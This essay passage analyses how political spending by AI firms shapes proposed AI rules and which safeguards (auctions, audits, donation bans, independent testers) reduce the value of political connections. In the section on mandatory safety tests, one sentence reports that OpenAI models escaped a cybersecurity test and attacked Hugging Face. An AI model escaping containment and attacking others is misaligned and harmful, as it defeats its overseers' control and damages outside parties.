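Or the money may go to lobbying instead of donations. In 1997 and 1998, interest groups spent about $3 billion on lobbying, ten times what their committees donated. For AI, the balance seems to have reversed, since the $180 million in gifts is nearly five times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have spent on lobbying since the start of 2024. The main reason is probably the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which led to much more election spending by companies and rich individuals. Some influence also barely shows up in spending records, as when officials depend on AI companies to explain the technology they regulate. *AI's Political Impact* credits active industry engagement with moving the European Union's approach towards innovation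 and competitiveness.

Ansolabehere and colleagues prefer the simpler explanation that people mostly give to politics as they give to charity. About 21 million Americans gave an average of $115 each in 2000, too little to expect a favour in return. Because candidates can raise money from these small donors, interest groups have little leverage. This explanation fits the AI money poorly, since a few donors gave most of it and some gave $25 million each. Even so, a donor who believes that AI will cure diseases, or that it might kill everyone, could give for reasons unrelated to profit.

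Free riding may also hold down spending, because a national rulebook would help every AI developer, including those that gave nothing to the campaign for it.

### Who gains from the rules they want?

The companies and their donors want different laws, and each side's critics suspect it of seeking an advantage. For each demand, we can ask whether it would raise rivals' costs and whether the public has good reason to want it anyway.

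Leading the Future's main demand, a national rulebook for AI, would probably lower costs for its backers' rivals too. Small developers would gain most for their size, since learning fifty sets of state rules is largely a fixed cost. There is also a fair public-interest case for uniform rules, since a company usually offers the same model in every state. The danger is that Congress overrides the state laws and puts little in their place. AI companies would then gain at the public's expense, because the public would bear more of the risk. A demand can therefore be rent-seeking even if it helps every competitor.

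So far, the AI industry has not obtained the policies it has spent money to promote, though the Campaign Legal Center argues that industries that spend heavily tend to do so. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring AI developers to disclose their safety practices, and in November 2026 Leading the Future was still campaigning for a federal law to override such rules.

**Mandatory safety tests.** Anthropic helped pass those three state laws and now wants Congress to go further. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that qualified third parties test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. The government could block a model that failed.

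This could raise rivals' costs. Suppose the tests for one model cost $20 million. A leading company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 percent of its revenue on them, while a challenger with $200 million would spend 10 percent. The computing threshold would exempt the smallest developers, but if it stayed fixed, it would cover more of them each year as computing became cheaper.

Critics see this as the purpose of the proposal. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, says the large labs' calls for safety look like a disguised anti-competitive scheme that would let "market-dominant" companies write the rules (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are reportedly planning a joint standards body, which adds to that worry. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that big business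 doesn't need to capture these rules because it came up with them. The former diplomat James Lewis told the New York Post, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

Amodei responds that AI has become dangerous enough to need the kind of oversight governments give aircraft and medicines. The proposal limits the power to block models to the four listed dangers and calls for protection against political favouritism. Amodei says Anthropic asked only for disclosure at first because binding rules written too early might have created pointless paperwork. The power to block a release would apply first to the most capable models, which Anthropic and its largest rivals make.

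The danger is real. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. A real danger can justify testing without justifying every detail of the rule, and those details would determine how much the rule protects the leading companies. The government could pay for small developers' tests, raise the threshold as computing gets cheaper, and keep the large labs from choosing the testers. Anthropic's support for changes like these would greatly weaken the charge of capture, while its opposition would strengthen it.

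So far Anthropic has the state laws and an executive order. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks they should go further. Anthropic's political spending also didn't stop the Pentagon from designating the company a supply-chain risk.

**Relief from antitrust law.** Mills reports that in September 2026 Amodei asked the government to mediate between AI companies or grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says that AI companies sought a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow development together. The broader exemption could do more harm to customers, because it could let competitors agree on when to release their products as well as discuss safety tests.

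The public case for a slowdown is that competition may push every company to move faster than it thinks safe, and none can slow down alone without losing customers. But an agreement to slow down would also protect the leading companies from one another, and customers would wait longer for better models. The agreement by itself wouldn't raise outsiders' costs, and it would give them time to catch up unless new safety rules held them back too.

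This may be why regulators worry when companies ask for safety rules and an antitrust exemption together. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that did so. A supporter could reply that the two requests belong together, since a slowdown does little for safety if other companies keep racing. The companies may also need an exemption less than they suggest. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already gives them several ways to work together on safety.

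A bill that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced in July 2026 would let AI companies share information about security threats. The senators say it would keep the ban on price-fixing. The Trump administration has called the broader exemption "moat-digging," which suggests that the companies' money and contacts haven't persuaded it.

**Faster drug approval.** Amodei also wants regulators to prepare for many more new medicines. Approval typically takes seven to eight years, and he predicts in the essay that AI will "jam or overload" the system unless agencies change it, for example by accepting computer simulations in place of some experiments once they prove reliable. Anthropic would gain if drug companies bought more AI, but the change would lower costs for every drug developer rather than raise them for rivals. Patients would get good drugs sooner, but some unsafe drugs might also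 be approved. If the reform worked, approvals would become less scarce, and drug companies would gain less from connections at the regulator.

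## Which safeguards reduce the value of connections

Faster drug approvals make a friend at the regulator less useful, because everyone else gets a prompt answer too. Other safeguards work in different ways. Suppose the gravel permit is worth $V$, a friend on the commission raises a firm's chance of getting it by $d$, and there is a chance $q$ that the favour comes to light and costs the firm $L$. The friend is then worth

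$$dV - qL$$

If a permit is worth $4 million to a firm, a friend raises the firm's chance of getting it from 50 to 80 percent, and the firm runs a 5 percent risk of losing $6 million, the friendship is worth $900,000. An auction lowers the permit's value to the firm, $V$, because the winner has to pay for it. Fixed rules, bans on donations and better-informed officials lower $d$, the amount by which the friend raises the firm's chance, while audits raise $q$, the risk of the loss.

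### Auctions and fixed rules

Auctions should work better when AI makes productive skill widely available. When firms bid openly against each other, the winner pays slightly more than the runner-up was willing to pay. If a county auctions the use of a riverbank, and the best firm could earn $4 million from it and the next best $3 million, the winner keeps about $1 million. If AI makes the firms nearly equal, at $4 million and $3.9 million, the winner keeps about $100,000 and the county gets about $3.9 million. Friendship with the county commissioner is then worth little unless the commissioner can keep rivals out of the auction.

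When governments buy things, they usually care about quality as well as price, so they have more reason to leave officials some discretion. In *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement*, Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues (2020) studied the drawbacks of this discretion in more than 200,000 Italian auctions for work on roads and public buildings between 2000 and 2016. They used a confidential list from Italy's domestic security agency to identify firms with an owner or senior employee under investigation for corruption. These firms won 17 percent of the contracts.

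Giving officials discretion made little difference by itself. In a negotiated procedure, officials choose which firms to invite, while an open auction lets any qualified firm bid. Investigated firms won negotiated procedures no more often than open auctions. But they won 1.9 percentage points more often, a relative increase of 11 percent, when officials invited fewer firms than the law required, and 1 percentage point more often when officials scored bids on criteria besides price.

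Italy then loosened its rules. By 2011 it had raised the limit for most negotiated contracts from €300,000 to €1 million, and the share of auctions that used the negotiated procedure grew from 10 percent in 2006 to 60 percent in 2012. Officials invited at least the required minimum number of bidders in 83 percent of them. Decarolis and colleagues calculate that investigated firms' wins rose by only 0.05 percent, while negotiated procedures cut delays by 14 percent. An investigation doesn't prove that a firm is corrupt, and the most careful corrupt firms may never have been investigated. Still, the results suggest that requiring a minimum number of bidders can prevent much of the harm from discretion.

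Strict rules also have drawbacks. The scored auctions had smaller cost overruns, so a town that always takes the cheapest bid may pay more later. Decarolis and colleagues cite a cross-country comparison in which tighter limits on discretion were associated with better results only where public administrations were weak. However, AI may strengthen the case for strict rules, because officials scoring equally polished plans have more room to favour a friend. A fixed rule can still be wasteful, as the cellular licence lotteries showed.

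### Donations and former officials

Lithuania already had many of the rules that the Italian results support. Firms submitted nine in ten bids through open procedures, most contracts went to the lowest bidder, and a national office monitored the tenders. Yet firms that donated to politicians won more often than other firms. *Political Contributions and Public Procurement* (Baltrunaite, 2020) found that after Lithuania banned corporate donations in January 2012, past donors' chance of winning a contract fell by five percentage points relative to other firms.

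The working paper, Baltrunaite (2017), uses about 600,000 bids from 2008 to 2013, in which the average bidder won 43 percent of the time. It argues that officials had probably been telling donors what their rivals bid. Suppose a job would cost a donor €80,000, and the donor would normally bid €90,000. If an official reveals that the only rival has bid €100,000, the donor can bid €99,900 and still win. This would explain why donors often won by narrow margins before the ban, and why their bids were lower after it. Donors' win rate also fell in tenders with several bidders, where a leak is useful, but not in those with only one.

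Donors to opposition parties also lost ground, and the decline began before the October 2012 parliamentary elections, so donors losing their allies in government is unlikely to fully explain it. Baltrunaite's estimate of the cost, almost 1 percent of national income, is less certain. It multiplies public purchases (about 14 percent of national income) by earlier donors' share of contracts (29 percent) and the fall in their prices after the ban (24 percent). This assumes that the ban caused the whole fall in prices and that the government got goods of the same quality.

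The same law gave parties money from the state budget, which soon supplied 66 percent of the largest parties' income. Critics of public funding say it favours established parties. A ban on donations also doesn't remove other ties, such as a firm employing a politician's relative, although Baltrunaite found no sign that individual donations or bribes replaced the corporate money.

Ties through former officials are harder to weaken. American law bars former senators from lobbying Congress for two years and former House members for one, but they may advise the people who do the lobbying. Such cooling-off periods mainly let connections weaken over time. If 15 percent of a former senator's friends in Congress leave each year, about 72 percent are still there after two years. Lobbyists' revenue falls when the senator they once worked for leaves office, so losing a contact matters, but that finding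 doesn't measure the effect of a cooling-off period. A longer ban would weaken more ties, but it could also discourage people from taking government jobs. An agency that needs AI engineers may struggle to hire any if they can't work in the industry for five years after leaving.

### Audits and disclosure

In 2003, Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery, auditing their accounts and public works, and publishing the reports online and through the media (EGAP, *Electoral Responses to Corruption Revelations*). Because the selection was random, researchers could fairly compare audited municipalities with the others. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan 2016) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 percent and made legal action 20 percent more likely. The sample covered 1,949 municipalities between 2006 and 2013 (J-PAL, *The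 Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*).

An 8 percent cut is useful but modest. A town that would otherwise have had 50 corrupt dealings would still have 46. Avis and colleagues modeled politicians' choices to work out why corruption fell, and they attribute most of the drop to fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution. An audit that only publishes its findings might therefore reduce corruption less than one that can lead to prosecution.

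The auditors also had some protection from capture. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim explain that the government recruited them on merit and sent them for only two weeks, too short to make many friends. Permanent staff, such as the clerks who write tenders, may stay after a mayor leaves, but Ferrali and Kim found little short-run improvement among them. Their managerial practices improved for four years, and only in highly corrupt towns.

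Frequent audits can also make honest officials timid. Voters may notice a corruption scandal more readily than a road that opens two years late, so a cautious official may follow every procedure even if it delays the road.

Disclosure is cheaper than an audit but weaker, because it works only if somebody reads the records and acts on them. Firms can also make the records uninformative to voters by sending almost every payment through one middleman. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* describes the group's complaint against two super PACs in the Leading the Future network. One of them, Think Big, reported that 96.8 percent of its spending went to a single recipient. The complaint alleges that the committees unlawfully concealed who ultimately received the money.

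### Competition and switching

A friend in government is less useful to a firm when more companies bid for a contract, because the friend has more rivals to keep out. Governments can attract more bidders by publishing tenders online and accepting bids from anywhere. Decarolis and colleagues cite research in which electronic procurement improved the quality of roads in India and reduced delays in Indonesia, possibly because firms had less contact with corrupt officials. But Lithuania published 99 percent of its auctions online in 2008, and political donors still had an advantage.

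A government can lose the benefit of competition after it signs the first contract. Suppose a county pays $2 million a year for AI software to process permits, and a rival offers equally good software for $1.5 million. Switching would save $2.5 million over five years, but if moving the data costs $3 million, the county won't switch. Requiring suppliers to use common formats (interoperability) might cut the moving cost to $1 million. The existing supplier would then have to lower its price or lose the contract, regardless of its political connections. This would help with the World Bank's concern that governments depend on AI suppliers because leaving them is expensive.

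The Anthropic dispute suggests that easy switching also lets officials punish a supplier while losing little themselves. A supplier therefore needs a right to a fair hearing too.

Antitrust law acts earlier, by keeping several firms in the market. A smaller leading firm has less rent to protect and less money to spend protecting it. But in Tullock's contest, ten equal rivals together spend more competing for the rent than two do, so breaking up a dominant firm could increase total lobbying even as it makes the outcome fairer. None of the studies of connections measures how an antitrust case changed the value of those connections, so the argument for antitrust here is mainly theoretical.

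### Officials who can check for themselves

An official who can't judge a technical claim has to trust someone else, often the company making the claim. Hiring engineers into government reduces that dependence. The direct evidence comes from government purchasing. Decarolis and colleagues cite studies in which limiting officials' discretion helped most where the buyers were least skilled. They also cite an experiment in which giving purchasing officers more control lowered prices. Better-trained officials may therefore need fewer rules.

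AI could make this safeguard much cheaper. The permit officer can use AI to check the gravel firm's traffic study, a job that once required a consultant. The check is less reassuring when the regulated company also supplies the AI. An agency that uses one OpenAI model to evaluate another should check the result with a rival company's model or its own staff.

Expertise doesn't make anyone honest, though. In Lithuania, an official who understood the tender well was just as able to leak the bids.

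### Licences, permits, approvals and contracts

The safeguards suit some AI decisions better than others. The matches in this table are inferences from studies of procurement, audits and tariffs, since nobody has yet tested the safeguards on AI.

| Decision | Safeguards that fit best | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences for chips | Written criteria, published decisions, an outside inspector | Officials can plead secrecy |
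| Data-centre permits | The same published terms for every large applicant | Influence over the terms |
| Approval of AI models | Testers assigned by lot, written reasons, a right to appeal | Influence over the standard |
| Government contracts | Enough bidders, limits on contractors' donations, easy switching | Leaks to favoured bidders |

Auctioning export licences would let the treasury collect the rent at a price no official had negotiated. But an auction would work badly for chips, because Nvidia would face few rival bidders and the government cares who receives the chips as well as how many leave the country. The government's 25 percent share of Nvidia's China sales takes some of the rent, but the president negotiated it personally, so access still matters. An outside inspector and a public list of licence refusals, perhaps published after a delay, would do more to reduce the value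 of access.

Published terms like Ohio's would suit data centres, but a county can't decide everything by formula. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building data centres in their area. A rule that approves any building within set limits would protect developers from favouritism, but it would stop neighbours from raising a problem its drafters hadn't foreseen.

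A new limit on political donations has the best legal prospects if it applies to government contractors. *The Politics of AI* (Bauer, 2026) proposes strengthening a 1940 law that restricts political spending by federal contractors, who include many AI companies. The law still allows contracting corporations to set up political committees. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that Perplexity, a government contractor, gave $100,000 to Leading the Future through a technically separate entity called Perplex AI.

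A stricter law would need to cover such affiliates, and executives' own donations would be harder to restrict. Bauer cites a *Forbes* estimate that ten of the AI executives who attended a recent White House meeting had together donated $145 million for the midterm elections. Such a law would also restrict companies that spend on politics to defend themselves against officials. Anthropic, for example, could lose some of its political protection while the Pentagon kept its power to designate suppliers.

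Campaign Legal Center wants clearer disclosure of who pays for elections, stronger enforcement of the rule that outside groups must act independently of candidates, and an end to the legal framework that allows unlimited spending. These changes would weaken ties between AI donors and politicians, but they would do little about a chief executive who asks the president for an export licence over dinner, since that request needn't involve a donation.

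### Checking who sent a comment

California's Senate Bill 1159, on AI in public comments, became law on September 30, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). It clarifies that an AI system is not a "person" entitled to take part in government proceedings, so an agency can disregard a comment that an automated agent submits on its own behalf. The law doesn't require identity checks. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recommended protecting people's right to use AI as an aid, which matters to a newcomer who needs help writing an objection.

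The law doesn't tell agencies how to recognise an AI system. According to Citizen Portal, when a colleague asked about enforcement, Cabaldon replied that "there's nothing to enforce in the bill" and that the difficulty lies in detection. Carnegie Endowment (2026) also calls verification at scale a practical challenge, but still treats the law's statement about who counts as a participant as important.

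Identity checks would deal with a different problem, the use of real people's names without their permission, as in the two Californian air-quality campaigns. An agency could catch this without checking everyone. Suppose one comment in ten is false. If 50 randomly chosen senders reply to a message asking whether they wrote in, the chance of finding at least one false comment is

$$1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 99.5\%$$

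With only five replies, as in the Southern California case, the chance falls to 41 percent. So the agency would need to phone or visit people until enough of them answered. (People who answer the phone may also differ from those who don't.)

Requiring everyone to prove their identity would catch more false names but discourage some real people, such as a gravel worker who wants to criticise the firm's permit anonymously. Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition opposed even the milder bill, arguing that it hindered participation without dealing properly with fraud, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Random checks seem the better first step, because they inconvenience few people and can show whether an agency has a serious problem.

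### Would a central AI regulator be captured?

Some critics think a specialised AI regulator would soon serve the companies it was meant to control. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws on Stigler and Olson to argue that large technology companies have more to gain from shaping AI rules than any ordinary citizen has from resisting them. An agency short of expertise would also turn to those companies for guidance. Dickinson prefers the general law on fraud, contracts and injuries, which applies to everyone and which judges can extend to new technologies case by case.

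California offers some support. Lobbying by the technology industry weakened the state's law on catastrophic AI risks before it passed, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). But the industry lobbied the legislature, so its influence didn't depend on having a central regulator. The weaker law may also have spared both small and large developers, so it is better evidence that the industry could resist rules than that it used them to keep out rivals.

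*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to set standards for leading AI developers and certify those that meet them. Ball prefers this to a central regulator or to relying on the general law alone. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance.

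Competition between inspectors could reward leniency. If one of five bodies is lenient and developers choose for themselves, all of them may choose that one, whereas a lottery would send it only a fifth of them. Ball's safeguards against such a race to the bottom include government oversight of the private bodies. That oversight may also need safeguards against capture, because protection from lawsuits is valuable and firms will lobby to get it on easy terms. Assigning inspectors by lot, as Brazil chose the towns it audited, would remove the incentive to please developers, but also some of the competition that Ball hopes will produce better methods.

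Supporters of a central regulator can reply that officials already have wide discretion over AI without one, as Anthropic and Nvidia have found. An agency that had to publish its reasons and face appeals might allow fewer private bargains. The general law also has weaknesses, since courts usually act after someone has been harmed, and a large company can afford a longer lawsuit than its victims can.

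The case against a central regulator is strongest when the regulator can block products. Companies could use that power to keep out rivals, so they have a strong reason to try to capture it. An agency that only tests models and publishes the results has fewer favors to offer, but it can't stop a dangerous release. If the government needs both powers, it could give them to separate offices, so that the office deciding whether to block a model doesn't choose who tests it.

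### What American constitutional law rules out

Neither Congress nor a US state can copy the whole Lithuanian reform. Federal law already bars corporations from giving directly to federal candidates or parties, but Lithuania also capped campaign spending, and the Supreme Court protects the unlimited independent spending that super PACs rely on.

On June 30, 2026, the Court went further and struck down limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates. The FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the only corruption Congress may target with such limits is quid pro quo, meaning money in exchange for an official act. The Court has rejected preventing "undue influence" as a reason for the limits. The quid pro quo standard excludes most political access, since a donor can gain a valuable hearing without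 anyone promising a decision.

Limits on gifts to candidates, rules against passing such gifts through a party, and disclosure requirements all remain, and the Court relied on them. The Brennan Center points out that in *Citizens United* itself, the Court upheld disclosure of donors by 8 votes to 1. Congress could therefore require groups that spend on elections to name their main donors. *The DISCLOSE Act of 2026* (2026), a summary from Senator Whitehouse's office, describes a bill that would do this. The summary reports that spending from undisclosed sources rose from under $5 million in 2006 to more than $1.9 billion in 2024. Bauer thinks the Court would probably also uphold a well-written limit on contractors, because such a limit is meant to keep the executive branch impartial.

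A second ruling affects any federal AI regulator. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court held 6–3 that the president may dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission without any of the causes Congress had required. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, reports that the decision overruled a 1935 precedent. Gibson Dunn, in *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, interprets the decision to mean that Congress can't protect members of any such commission with executive power from dismissal at will.

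An AI agency could have a bipartisan board and long terms of office, but the president could still remove its members. Capture by industry is therefore only part of the danger, because a company with connections in the White House might not need any at the agency. The Supreme Court let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, keep her job while her case continues, but it ruled narrowly and referred to the country's tradition of independent central banking, which an AI regulator couldn't claim.

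Congress can still require an AI agency to hold hearings, give written reasons and let courts review its decisions. State agencies are another possibility, because the ruling concerns the president's control of the federal executive. But they do not issue export licences or award Pentagon contracts, and Congress might override state AI laws.

### Who writes the safeguards?

The people who gain from connections also influence proposals to restrict them. Politicians may want to keep their donors, officials may want to keep their discretion, and the existing gravel firm may want both arrangements to continue. This is a more serious objection to the safeguards than any of their side effects, because it suggests that governments will adopt only the weak ones.

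Yet some of the stronger safeguards did become law. In Lithuania, the law that banned corporate donations to politicians also gave their parties public money. In Brazil, the federal government ordered audits of local governments' use of federal money, so it was not itself under inspection. In the United States, Congress authorised spectrum auctions in 1993 as part of a deficit-reduction law, and the auctions raised billions of dollars for the Treasury. Each reform gave the people who approved it something in return or placed most of the burden on someone else.

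California's bill on AI comments is an example of the easier kind of reform. It passed 74 to 0 in the Assembly and 37 to 0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). Many local governments, which have to read the comments, supported it. The law does not reduce the advantage of a lobbyist who knows a board's members, which may help explain why it met so little resistance.

Established firms can also win exemptions, as Ohio's existing data centres did. A reform may need such an exemption to pass, and the exemption does the public less harm if it has an end date.

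A delay before a safeguard takes effect gives firms time to seek favors under the old rules. Lithuania's parliament passed its ban on corporate donations on December 6, 2011, to take effect on January 1. Parties received 162 corporate donations that December, 158 of them after the vote. These late donations seem to have bought little. Baltrunaite found no evidence that the ban affected the chances of winning public contracts for firms that first donated that month. A rush to obtain twenty-year permits before a new rule takes effect could do much more lasting harm.

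Reform also gets harder once people have paid for a privilege. If the gravel firm bought its riverbank at a price that included the permit, opening the county to rivals would take money from an owner who never received a favour. Tullock called this the "transitional gains trap". Data-centre sites with grid connections are already becoming this kind of property. Congress hasn't yet required a federal licence to release an AI model, so it could still write the rules for one before any company has a licence to defend.
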